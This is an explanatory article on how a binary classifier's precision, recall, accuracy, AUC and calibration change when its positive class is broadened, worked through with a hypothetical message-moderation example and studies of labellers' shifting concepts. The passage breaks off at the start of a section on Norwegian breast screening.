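# How classifiers and their error rates change when the positive class is broadened

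## Scores, thresholds and the figures used to grade a classifier

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, called positive and negative. The positive class is whatever the classifier's builders want to find, such as spam among emails, malignant growths among ovarian tumours, or threats among messages on a social platform.

Someone must define what counts as positive before a classifier can be trained or graded, and there is often more than one reasonable definition. American courts, for example, use statistical tools to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the share of positive cases among the same defendants at 20 to 30% if "positive" means any new arrest, and at 2 to 5% in most jurisdictions if it means an arrest for a violent felony. A performance figure for such a tool means little unless the reader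 knows which definition was used.

### From features to a decision

A classifier combines features, which are measurable facts about a case, into a single number called the score. The features of a message might be its words, the hour it was sent and the number of earlier complaints about the sender. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm works through cases that people have already labelled positive or negative, and adjusts the weights until positive cases tend to score high and negative cases low. A neural network does a much longer calculation, but it can also produce a single score.

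To turn scores into decisions, the user picks a threshold, and the classifier flags (predicts "positive" for) every case that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a message that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.41. With a threshold of 0.4, it flags both. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the classifier finds at least as many positive cases as before and raises at least as many false alarms.

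A classifier's score is separate from the decision to flag a case. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, compares them to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. Two people can agree on the chance of rain and still decide differently about the umbrella. The library's default threshold for flagging a case is 0.5, which the guide calls "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

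### Ten thousand messages

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages and careful human readers sort all of them. They find 100 threats, 300 messages that are hostile but not threats (insults, say), and 9,600 that are neither. Classifier A, which its builders trained to find threats, flags 296 of the 10,000:

| | Threats | Hostile, not threats | Neither | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 96 | 296 |
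| Not flagged | 20 | 180 | 9,504 | 9,704 |
| All | 100 | 300 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the large share of mistaken flags that fall on hostile messages is realistic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate how common rule-breaking content is, using a language model as the labeller. When experts reviewed the model's false alarms, they typically found content that was borderline under the policy, and rarely found harmless content.

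To grade classifier A, one compares its flags with the reference labels, here the human readers' verdicts. As long as "positive" means "threat", the hostile messages belong with the other negatives, and the table shrinks to two columns:

| | Threat | Not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 216 false positives |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 9,684 true negatives |

The false positives are false alarms and the false negatives are misses. Six of the usual figures come straight from these four counts.

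| Figure | Definition | Classifier A, finding threats |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all cases that are positive | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Flag rate | share of all cases that get a flag | 296 / 10,000 = 2.96% |
| Accuracy | share of all cases that the classifier gets right | (80 + 9,684) / 10,000 = 97.64% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are positive | 80 / 296 = 27.0% |
| Recall | share of positive cases that get a flag | 80 / 100 = 80% |
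| False-positive rate | share of negative cases that get a flag | 216 / 9,900 = 2.2% |

Precision and recall are easy to confuse, because both have the 80 true positives on top. Precision divides them by the flags and recall by the threats. (Medical papers call precision the positive predictive value, and recall the sensitivity.)

Precision depends strongly on the base rate, which is a property of the messages rather than the classifier. If a platform had many more threats, say 1,000 in every 10,000 messages, and classifier A kept its recall of 80% and its false-positive rate of 2.2%, it would flag 800 threats and about 196 other messages, giving a precision of 80%. Precision would rise without any improvement in the classifier, because there would be more threats to find and fewer harmless messages to flag by mistake.

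According to Pollanen, at a base rate of 1%, at least half of a classifier's flags are right only if it flags positive cases at 99 or more times the rate at which it flags negative ones. Classifier A flags 80% of positive cases and 2.2% of negative ones, a ratio of about 37. That is far above the 2 to 6 that Pollanen finds in published evidence on the courts' tools, but nearly three in four of Classifier A's flags are still wrong at this base rate.

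### Accuracy when positives are rare

High accuracy does not show that a classifier can find threats. A classifier that never flags anything misses all 100 threats but is right about the 9,900 other messages, so its accuracy is 99%, which is higher than classifier A's 97.64%.

Accuracy is the average of the success rates on positive cases (recall) and negative cases (one minus the false-positive rate), weighted by class size. At a base rate of 1%, recall has a weight of 1%. If classifier A found the 20 threats it now misses, with no new false alarms, its recall would rise from 80% to 100%, but its accuracy would rise only from 97.64% to 97.84%.

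Accuracy is more informative when the classes are of similar size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the threshold doctors commonly use, ADNEX classified 710 of the women correctly, an accuracy of 79%. Calling every tumour benign would have been right for 460 women, or 51%. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate, since ADNEX's 79% is well above what this simple rule achieves, while the 97.64% on the messages is lower than the accuracy of flagging none of them.

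### Grading the scores themselves

All six figures in the table depend on the threshold, apart from the base rate. Two other measures look at the scores directly.

The AUC measures how well the scores rank cases. Take every possible pair of one threat and one message that is not a threat. There are 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs. The AUC is the share of them in which the threat has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every threat outranks every other message. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other.)

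The counts at a single threshold limit the AUC but do not determine it. Each of the 80 flagged threats must outrank each of the 9,684 unflagged messages that are not threats, which gives 774,720 correctly ordered pairs. The 20 missed threats must all rank below the 216 false alarms, so 4,320 pairs are in the wrong order. The remaining pairs could be in either order. Classifier A's AUC therefore lies between 0.78 and 0.996, and narrowing that range would require the scores themselves.

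A classifier is calibrated if, at every score, the proportion of cases that are positive matches the score. If classifier A is calibrated and gives 200 messages a score of 0.3, about 0.3 × 200 = 60 of them should be threats. A quick overall check is to compare the sum of all the scores with the number of positive cases. ADNEX fails this check, because Van Calster and colleagues counted 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its scores. Its AUC on the same women was 0.91, so it was good at telling which of two women was more likely to have cancer, but its probabilities were too low on average.

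A classifier can rank cases well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. In a thought experiment, Van Calster and colleagues divide every ADNEX score by 100. The AUC stays at 0.91 because the order of the scores is the same, but even a woman with an extremely high risk of cancer would now seem to need no major surgery. Conversely, a classifier that gives each of the 10,000 messages a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, since 1% of them are threats, but its AUC is 0.5 because it can't distinguish threats from other messages.

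### Where to put the threshold

A case's features seldom determine whether it is positive. "See you after school" may be a threat or an arrangement between friends, and a classifier given only the words cannot distinguish the two. The probability that a case with features x is positive is written η(x) (the Greek letter eta). If 100 messages have exactly the same features and 30 of them are threats, then η(x) is 0.3 for all of them, and any rule with a fixed threshold must give them all the same label.

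Flagging those 100 messages produces 70 errors, and not flagging them produces 30. If 60 of them were threats, flagging would produce 40 errors and not flagging would produce 60. In general, flagging is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and not flagging is wrong with probability η(x), so flagging is less likely to be wrong exactly when η(x) is above one half. A decision about one kind of message does not affect the errors on any other kind, so choosing the option less likely to be wrong for each kind minimises the average number of errors among all rules that use the same features.

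This also explains how flagging nothing could do so well. When threats are rare and the features are not very informative, η(x) may exceed one half for few messages or none, and the rule with the fewest errors then flags hardly anything. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, reports that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single leaf that puts every case in the common class.

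Fewest errors is the right goal only if all errors are equally bad. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. Flagging a case then has an expected cost of F × (1 − η(x)), and not flagging it has an expected cost of M × η(x). Flagging is cheaper when

η(x) > F / (F + M).

With equal costs the right-hand side is one half, as before. It is 1/10 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It can then make sense to treat a case as positive when it is probably negative. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

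Doctors often use a threshold of 10% with ADNEX to decide between advanced and conservative surgery. This means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). These doctors could agree about every patient's probability of cancer and still choose advanced surgery for different patients, because the threshold depends on a judgement about harm that data on tumours can't supply.

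The formula assumes η(x) is known. In practice we have only the classifier's score, which can replace η(x) only if it is calibrated, at least near the threshold. Accuracy is a poor way to check this. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the ADNEX scores to fit the women in their test, calibration and recall improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. The corrected model gave more false alarms, which is appropriate at a 10% threshold when the earlier scores were too low, but accuracy counts a false alarm as just as bad as a missed cancer.

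Whether classifier A is better than flagging nothing also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Flagging nothing misses all 100 threats, while classifier A misses 20 and raises 216 false alarms. Classifier A avoids 80 misses, so it is better if a missed threat is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm (216/80). A platform that sends each flagged message to a human reviewer would probably consider a missed threat far worse than that. The answer is less obvious if the platform deletes flagged messages automatically.

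### A change of rule

Suppose the platform now broadens its definition of "positive" from threats alone (the narrow definition) to threats and hostile messages (the broad definition). The 100 threats (the core cases) are positive under both definitions. The 300 hostile messages (the added cases) are positive only under the broad definition. The other 9,600 messages are negative under both.

The platform has broadened its positive class, but classifier A is unchanged. It gives every message the same score as before and flags the same 296. Of the newly positive messages, it flags 120, which change from false positives to true positives, and misses 180, which change from true negatives to false negatives. This can change its precision, recall and other figures.

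## What counts as broadening the positive class

A new definition broadens the positive class if it adds at least one case and removes none. The core cases make up a share π of all cases and the added cases a share δ, so the base rate rises from π to π + δ. On the platform, it rises from 1% to 4%.

To find out whether a change of definition is a broadening, label the same cases under both definitions and count the combinations:

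| | Positive under the broad definition | Negative under the broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Positive under the narrow definition | 100 | 0 |
| Negative under the narrow definition | 300 | 9,600 |

A broadening should leave the top right cell empty, but labelling mistakes can put cases there even when the definitions are nested. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) compares a definition of assassination with a stricter version that counts only attacks in which the target dies. Any text that meets the stricter version also meets the looser one, yet language models that had accepted a text under the stricter version accepted it under the looser one only 90.4 to 95.5% of the time. A few cases in that cell therefore don't prove that the definitions aren't nested, and someone has to read them to tell whether they are labelling mistakes.

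Broadening the positive class either raises η(x) or leaves it unchanged, because the new η(x) is the old one plus the probability that a case with features x is an added case. If 30 of 100 messages reading "See you after school" are threats and another 20 are taunts, adding taunts to a positive class of threats raises η(x) from 0.3 to 0.5.

### Changes that look like broadening

Four other changes can produce similar symptoms, such as more flags or more positives.

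| Change | Labels on existing messages | Messages arriving | Classifier A's flags on existing messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader definition | 300 go from negative to positive | same | same |
| Lower threshold | same | same | more |
| More threats, same definition | same | more threats | same |
| Different mix of messages | same | different | same |
| Random label error | some change, in both directions | same | same |

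Lowering the threshold makes classifier A flag more hostile messages, so its output may come to look like that of a classifier built for the broad definition. But human readers would still find only 100 positives. (The two can blur if the readers themselves use a scale. If they rate hostility from 0 to 10 and "positive" means 8 or more, then moving the cut-off to 5 is a broadening, because it changes the labels.)

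A changed base rate is easier to mistake for a broadening. Suppose the narrow definition still applies, but a feud breaks out and the next 10,000 messages contain 400 threats. The base rate is now 4%, the same as under the broad definition. At its old recall and false-positive rate, classifier A would flag about 529 of these messages (320 threats and 209 others), whereas broadening the definition leaves the number of flags at 296. Every positive during the feud is also a threat, while three in four positives under the broad definition are hostile messages that threaten nobody. Terminology can add to the confusion. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) uses "label drift" for a change in how common each class is, but discusses changes in how people label under the same heading.

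The mix of messages can also change while η(x) stays the same for every x. If more messages arrive at night, and night-time messages are more often threats, the share of threats goes up, even though a night-time message with given words is as likely to be a threat as before.

Random label error is hard to tell from broadening when positives are rare. If readers mislabel a random 1% of messages, about 1 of the 100 threats loses its positive label and about 99 of the 9,900 other messages gain one. The number of positive labels nearly doubles, and almost all the changes add positives. Unlike with broadening, though, about 96 of the 99 new positives are neither threatening nor hostile. A second group of readers would also mislabel different messages, while a second group applying the broad definition would pick out the same 300.

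### Three readings of the same labels

Suppose Ana's team and Ben's team receive the same spreadsheet of the 10,000 messages, with classifier A's flags, the old labels (100 positives) and the new labels (400 positives). Ana believes the platform has changed its rule and now wants to find hostile messages as well as threats. Ben believes the platform still wants only threats, and that a new group of readers misunderstood the instructions.

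Classifier A flagged the message "Nobody here can stand you", which Ana counts as a true positive and Ben as a false positive. They disagree about every other hostile message too, because Ana counts those that classifier A did not flag as misses and Ben counts them as correct decisions. They disagree about what the platform wants, so they would have to ask the platform. Neither has miscalculated, and another million messages labeled by the same readers would not settle the disagreement.

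Carla thinks the platform wanted to find all abuse from the start, but the earlier readers marked only threats, perhaps because they worked from users' complaints, which are mostly about threats. She grades every message as Ana does, but they disagree about classifier A's old precision of 27%. Ana considers it correct for the old goal, while Carla thinks it was too low even when the platform calculated it, because 120 of the 216 supposed false alarms had been flagged correctly.

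| Reading | What the platform wants | Old labels | New labels | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed target (Ana) | first threats, now also hostile messages | right for the old target | right for the new target | rescore, retrain and recalibrate against the new labels |
| Labelling error (Ben) | threats throughout | right | wrong on 300 messages | use methods for learning from noisy labels |
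| Missed positives (Carla) | threats and hostile messages throughout | 300 positives missing | right | use positive-unlabeled learning and estimate the share of positives |

Under Ana's reading, the main job is to relabel old data to fit the new rule. The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023), a practical guide to labelling text, warns that changing the guidelines late means correcting all the earlier labels. A broadening requires less checking, because every old positive stays positive and only the old negatives need another look. When positives are rare, this saves almost no work, since 9,900 of the 10,000 messages are old negatives. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) reduces the work by splitting the affected records into those that a program can relabel by a fixed rule and ambiguous ones that need a person. For instance, if the earlier readers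 had tagged insults separately, a program could relabel those.

Ben must learn from wrong labels and Carla must learn when positives are missing, and each faces a difficult version of the problem. The simplest models of label error assume class-conditional noise, in which every message that isn't a threat has the same chance of a wrong label, here 300 in 9,900 or about 3%. In Ben's data the chance is 100% for hostile messages and zero for the rest, so the noise is instance-dependent.

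Positive-unlabeled learning, which Carla needs, starts from some known positives and a pool of unlabelled cases. Her pool is the 9,900 messages that the earlier readers did not mark, and the share of positives in it, α, is about 3%. These methods often assume that every positive was equally likely to be labelled (selected completely at random). Her data strongly violate that assumption, because the readers marked every threat and no insult.

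*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit that may help in choosing between the readings. It addresses a related problem, in which a language model's labels disagree with the reference labels. The auditor checks which label the codebook (the written instructions for labelling) supports. If the codebook clearly supports the reference label, the model made an error. If it does not clearly support that label, or if similar documents have inconsistent labels, the reference labels are suspect. If the codebook lacks the criterion needed to separate the cases, rewording it cannot settle the disagreement.

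The same question helps with the spreadsheet. The codebook supports Ben if it has always excluded insults, and Carla if it has always included them. If it has never mentioned insults, someone at the platform has to decide, and including them puts everyone in Ana's position from then on. The answer may also differ from case to case. For example, the platform might want racial insults in the positive class but consider the labels on swearing mistakes.

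### Overlapping definitions and merged categories

A larger class is broader only if it still contains everything in the old one. Suppose the platform replaces "threats" with "messages that frighten the recipient", and readers find 400 of these, made up of 90 threats and 310 other messages. The base rate again goes from 1% to 4%, but ten threats that frightened nobody have left the positive class. The definitions overlap, but neither contains the other, as with successive definitions of sepsis. Some of classifier A's 80 correct flags may now be false alarms, which can't happen when a class is broadened. One can treat such a change as two steps, broadening the class to the 410 messages that meet either definition and then narrowing it by removing the ten.

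Platforms also merge categories, for example by putting threats and hostile messages into one class called "unsafe". This is a broadening for a classifier trained on either category, because the merged class contains every message in the original class. How much the class broadens depends on which category the classifier was trained on. With threats as the core cases, π = 1% and δ = 3%, whereas with hostile messages as the core cases, π = 3% and δ = 1%.

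The added cases also don't have to resemble the core cases for the definitions to nest. Classifier A flags 40% of hostile messages, presumably because insults and threats share some vocabulary. It would probably flag few recipes for explosives, but adding those to "unsafe" would also count as broadening the class. However, if someone later replaces the list of merged categories with a general phrase such as "content likely to cause serious harm", that phrase may exclude petty threats, and then the definitions no longer nest.

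### Broadening that nobody decided on

A labeller's idea of the positive class can change even when the written rule stays the same. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this "concept evolution" and point out that it makes labels inconsistent. The best-known experiments suggest that a labeller's idea of the class can broaden when positives become rare.

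Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, fell in steps over the next 150, and stayed at 6% for the last 650. The first group judged dots the same way at the end as at the start. Once blue dots had become rare, the second group began to call some dots blue that it had earlier said were not.

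This first study had only 21 participants, but Levari and colleagues repeated it with variations. They told 39 students beforehand whether blue dots would become less common, and those told to expect a decrease still widened their idea of blue. An abrupt drop in the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% had the same effect as a gradual one. When the share rose from 6% to 50%, participants narrowed the category.

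In another variation, with 91 students, some were told to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and others were also offered $10 for being among the five most consistent participants. Both groups still widened the category. The paper's summary doesn't mention that the coefficient measuring the shift in the statistical model was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The money seems to have weakened the effect without removing it, and the instruction by itself did not help.

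The effect also appeared in judgements closer to those of a content moderator. Forty-eight students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, while the share from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. Another 84 acted as an ethics board for 240 research proposals, while the share of unethical ones fell from 33.3% to about 4%. In both studies, students for whom the clear cases had become rare became harsher on the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching.

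It is unclear whether these participants made mistakes or changed the target. Levari and colleagues write that the expansion "occurred when it should not have", which is Ben's reading. But they also write that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer, so it is not obvious what the mistake could be. Ben's reading is most convincing for the students who were told to be consistent, since they had a standard to break. Levari and colleagues also say that the right response depends on the concept. A shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not start finding tumours in healthy patients.

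### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Other research had found the opposite, that people who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, tend to become stricter and miss more of them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They had 51 people judge the colour of 600 dots in each of two sessions, and told them "right" or "wrong" after every answer in only one session. In each session the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Without feedback, people then called more of the ambiguous dots blue, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue and even rejected some clearly blue ones. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was mainly in where they drew the boundary. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded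 from bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback session first did not widen the category in the later session without feedback.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people respond to whatever they can see of their own performance. Someone without feedback notices a long run of "no" answers and suspects they have become too strict. Someone with feedback notices that most of their errors are now false alarms, simply because most cases are negative, and becomes more cautious about saying "yes".

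Later work supports the claim about feedback much better than the claim about widening. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports over 300,000 judgements from 803 people who sorted skin cancers from harmless moles on a commercial app for labelling medical images. With feedback, people were stricter about what they called cancer when 20% of the images showed it than when 50% did. Without feedback, they were very slightly more lenient at 20%, but the difference was not significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found the same pattern in 25 novices and 21 medical professionals who looked for abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became stricter when abnormal cells were rare, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. However, *The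 low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) did find more false alarms in a letter-search task among 98 people who searched for rare targets without feedback.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. On average, people became much stricter about reporting targets when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations, and the shift was larger when feedback followed every trial. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The finding also may not apply to labelling messages one at a time, which is a different task from searching a cluttered picture.

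Direct attempts to replicate the widening have had mixed results. Lukas Roeseler wrote in March 2026 on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page seeking replication partners, that he had reproduced the first dot study from the original data, but that a student of his had failed to replicate it with new participants online. In 2024, Clearer Thinking reran a related experiment in which women judged whether pictures of bodies were overweight while thin bodies became more common. The rerun found no significant shift among 201 women, whereas the original had found one among 419. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the design showed few of the bodies that people found ambiguous, where a shift would appear.

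The widening looks most dependable when the category has no clear standard and people have neither feedback nor any idea how common positives are. Even then, it depends on the range of cases. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari later found the widening shrinks or disappears if more extreme examples of the rare category appear as it becomes rarer. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on examples whose prevalence shifted, and it erred in the other direction, putting ambiguous cases in the common category and finding only 61% of the rare one. A classifier and the people who label its data could therefore disagree more as positives become rare.

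### Long labelling projects

Hostility has no clear standard, and readers who label messages for a year seldom learn whether their labels were right. Suppose the platform bans its worst users, and threats fall from 100 to 20 in every 10,000 messages while hostile messages stay at 300. If the readers gradually come to count 80 of the hostile messages as threats, they will still report 100 threats. The platform would conclude that the bans had achieved nothing, although threats had fallen by 80%. Classifier A would also seem to have got worse. If it still flags 80% of real threats and 40% of those 80 hostile messages, it catches 16 + 32 = 48 of the 100 messages labelled as threats, so its measured recall falls from 80% to 48%.

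The experiments don't show that this will happen to a particular team of readers, but the platform could check with little effort by setting aside 200 borderline messages from the first month and mixing them in with new ones every few months. If readers change 30 of them from negative to positive and 2 the other way, the class has broadened. If they change 16 each way, the readers are inconsistent, but the boundary has probably stayed where it was. The messages must be borderline because a reader whose boundary has moved will still label clear cases, such as death threats and birthday greetings, as before.

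Giving readers feedback after every answer is a risky remedy, because feedback is what made people stricter about rare targets. The effect can also outlast the session. In Wolfe's data, a block of images with feedback shifted people's judgements in the next block, and the length of the delay made no significant difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues propose mixing in a limited number of cases with known answers and giving feedback only on those, but they note that this adds work and that the effects of partial feedback are unknown.

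To measure a trend, it is safer to store a sample of messages from each month and have the same readers label them all at the end, in random order and without dates. Their idea of a threat may still shift as they work, but that will affect every month alike.

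## The same predictions scored against a wider definition

When the platform grades classifier A's 296 flags under the broad definition, the four counts become:

| | Threat or hostile | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 true positives | 96 false positives |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives | 9,504 true negatives |

| Figure | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 4% |
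| Flag rate | 2.96% | 2.96% |
| Precision | 27.0% | 67.6% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | 97.64% | 97.04% |

Precision has more than doubled and recall has dropped by 30 percentage points, although the classifier's output is identical.

### What each figure depends on

The direction and size of these changes depend largely on q, the share of the added cases that the classifier flags. Classifier A flags 120 of the 300 hostile messages, so its q is 40%.

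Precision is the simplest case, because the number of flags doesn't change. The true positives gain the added cases that were already among the flags, which make up a share δq of all messages. Therefore

new precision = old precision + δq / flag rate.

For classifier A the gain is (0.03 × 0.4) / 0.0296, or 40.5 percentage points. No factor in that expression can be negative, so broadening the positive class never lowers the precision of a fixed set of flags. Even a classifier that flagged 296 messages at random would have a precision of about 1% under the narrow definition and about 4% under the broad one, a gain equal to δ. A gain larger than δ shows that the classifier flags added cases more often than it flags messages in general.

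With recall, the number of positives in the denominator grows:

new recall = (π × old recall + δ × q) / (π + δ).

The new recall is an average of the old recall and q (the share of added cases that the classifier flags), weighted by the numbers of core and added cases. There are three hostile messages for every threat, so classifier A's new recall is a quarter of 80% plus three quarters of 40%, or 50%. Recall falls whenever q is below the old recall, as one would usually expect with a classifier that learned to find only the core cases.

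The old false-positive rate was also an average. Under the narrow definition, the negatives were 300 hostile messages, of which classifier A flagged 40%, and 9,600 others, of which it flagged 1%. Together these gave 2.2%:

old false-positive rate = (δ × q + (1 − π − δ) × new false-positive rate) / (1 − π).

Broadening the positive class removes the hostile messages from the negatives, leaving the 1% false-positive rate on the rest. Because the false-positive rate is an average over the negatives, it falls if q is higher than the old rate and rises if q is lower. For example, if the 300 added messages had been recipes for explosives and classifier A had flagged none of them, its 216 false alarms would be out of 9,600 negatives instead of 9,900, and the rate would rise from 2.18% to 2.25%.

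Each added case that the classifier flagged changes from wrong to right, and each one it did not flag changes from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore changes by δq − δ(1 − q), or δ(2q − 1), so it rises only if the classifier flagged more than half of the added cases. Classifier A gains 120 correct answers and loses 180, a net loss of 60 in 10,000.

Many evaluations also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flags and positives. Broadening the positive class raises classifier A's F1 from 160/396 = 0.40 to 400/696 = 0.57. It adds 2 × 120 to the numerator and 300 to the denominator, so F1 rises if 2q is greater than the old F1.

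| Figure | Improves when q is above | For classifier A |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | zero | 0% |
| False-positive rate | the old false-positive rate | 2.2% |
| F1 | half the old F1 | 20.2% |
| Accuracy | one half | 50% |
| Recall | the old recall | 80% |

When q is 40%, classifier A's precision, false-positive rate and F1 improve, but its accuracy and recall get worse. Reporting only one of these figures could make the same change of labels look like progress or decline.

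### Is the classifier more useful than before?

Classifier A's accuracy has fallen slightly, but it is now more accurate than a classifier that never flags anything. That classifier's accuracy has dropped from 99% to 96% because it misses all the added cases. Classifier A was 1.36 percentage points behind it and is now 1.04 points ahead. Broadening the definition always improves a classifier's accuracy relative to flagging nothing, by 2δq.

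Under the narrow definition, classifier A is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. It is better under the broad definition even if a miss is only half as bad as a false alarm, because it avoids 200 misses and raises 96 false alarms.

However, its flags now improve less on picking messages at random. A flagged message used to be 27 times as likely to be positive as a random message (27.0% against 1%), and is now about 17 times as likely (67.6% against 4%). This ratio, often called lift, equals recall divided by the flag rate. Since the flag rate is fixed, lift falls with recall, even though precision has risen. A reviewer working through the flags will still find more positives per hour than before.

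Broadening can also change which of two classifiers is better. Suppose a second classifier flags 200 messages, of which 90 are threats, 30 are hostile messages and 80 are neither.

| | Precision, narrow | Recall, narrow | Precision, broad | Recall, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 27.0% | 80% | 67.6% | 50% |
| Rival | 45.0% | 90% | 60.0% | 30% |

The rival is better on both figures under the narrow definition and worse on both under the broad one. The platform could not have foreseen this from the narrow figures, because they don't show how many of the false alarms were hostile messages rather than harmless ones.

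Updating classifier A's precision takes much less relabeling than updating its recall. For precision, readers need to recheck only its 216 old false alarms. Its new recall also depends on the 180 hostile messages it missed, which are among the 9,684 unflagged messages. If readers relabel a random 1,000 unflagged messages, they can expect to find about 19 hostile ones, and sampling error alone would leave the recall estimate anywhere between roughly 42% and 62%.

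### Splitting the AUC

The AUC compares pairs of cases, so the effect of broadening depends on which pairs drop out of the comparison and which come in. Call the cases that are negative under both definitions the rest. There are then three kinds of pair, and each has its own AUC:

- core–rest: how often a threat outscores a message that is neither threatening nor hostile
- added–rest: how often a hostile message outscores such a message
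- core–added: how often a threat outscores a hostile message

Under the narrow definition, the classifier has to rank threats above everything else. Under the broad one, it has to rank threats and hostile messages above the rest. So

old AUC = (δ × core–added + (1 − π − δ) × core–rest) / (1 − π)

new AUC = (π × core–rest + δ × added–rest) / (π + δ).

These are instances of a more general result by Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. The AUC for a population made up of several groups is the average of the AUCs for every pairing of one group's positives with the same or another group's negatives, weighted by how common each pairing is. The AUC for a single pairing can be far from this average. Kallus and Zhou trained a score on data about American defendants to rank those who did not reoffend above those who reoffended violently. Its AUC was 0.74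 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, but only 0.60 when they compared Black defendants who did not reoffend with white defendants who did. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write the same average in terms of pair counts and give an example of a classifier that has an overall AUC of 0.89 but does no better than chance in one group.

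In the platform's case, 960,000 core–rest pairs count under both definitions. Broadening the positive class removes the 30,000 core–added pairs, since both messages are now positive, and brings in 2,880,000 added–rest pairs. Three quarters of the new AUC therefore measures how well a classifier built to find threats separates insults from ordinary messages.

Classifier A's counts don't fix its three AUCs, but suppose they are 0.97 for core–rest, 0.85 for added–rest and 0.80 for core–added. Its AUC then falls from 0.965 to 0.88. In general, the AUC rises when

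core–rest − added–rest < (π + δ) / (1 − π) × (core–rest − core–added).

When positives are rare, the fraction on the right is small (about 0.04 here), so the condition is hard to meet. With the assumed values, the added–rest AUC would have to exceed 0.963, almost as high as the 0.97 for threats.

A classifier that scores added cases exactly as it scores core cases does meet the condition, provided it ranks positives better than chance. The core–added pairs are then coin flips, and the AUC goes up when they drop out. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the formula for this situation, in which some of the supposed negatives are positives that nobody has labelled:

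new AUC = (old AUC − α/2) / (1 − α).

Here α is the share of added cases among the old negatives, about 3%. The formula would give classifier A a new AUC of about 0.98, well above the 0.88 it has if the supposed values are right. Jain and colleagues' companion formula for the false-positive rate gives a rate below zero, so their assumption can't hold for classifier A. If classifier A flagged 80% of hostile messages, as it does threats, it would have flagged 240 of them, but it had only 216 false alarms in total.

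*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about wrong labels in general. The size of their effect on the AUC depends on how many labels change and whether the classifier ranks the affected cases about as well as the others.

### A million mammograms

Norway's breast-screening programme provides a real example of a broad positive class that contains a narrower one. Under the narrow definition, a mammogram is positive if the radiologists who read it called the woman back and found cancer. The broad definition also includes mammograms followed by an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed within two years of a screening that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

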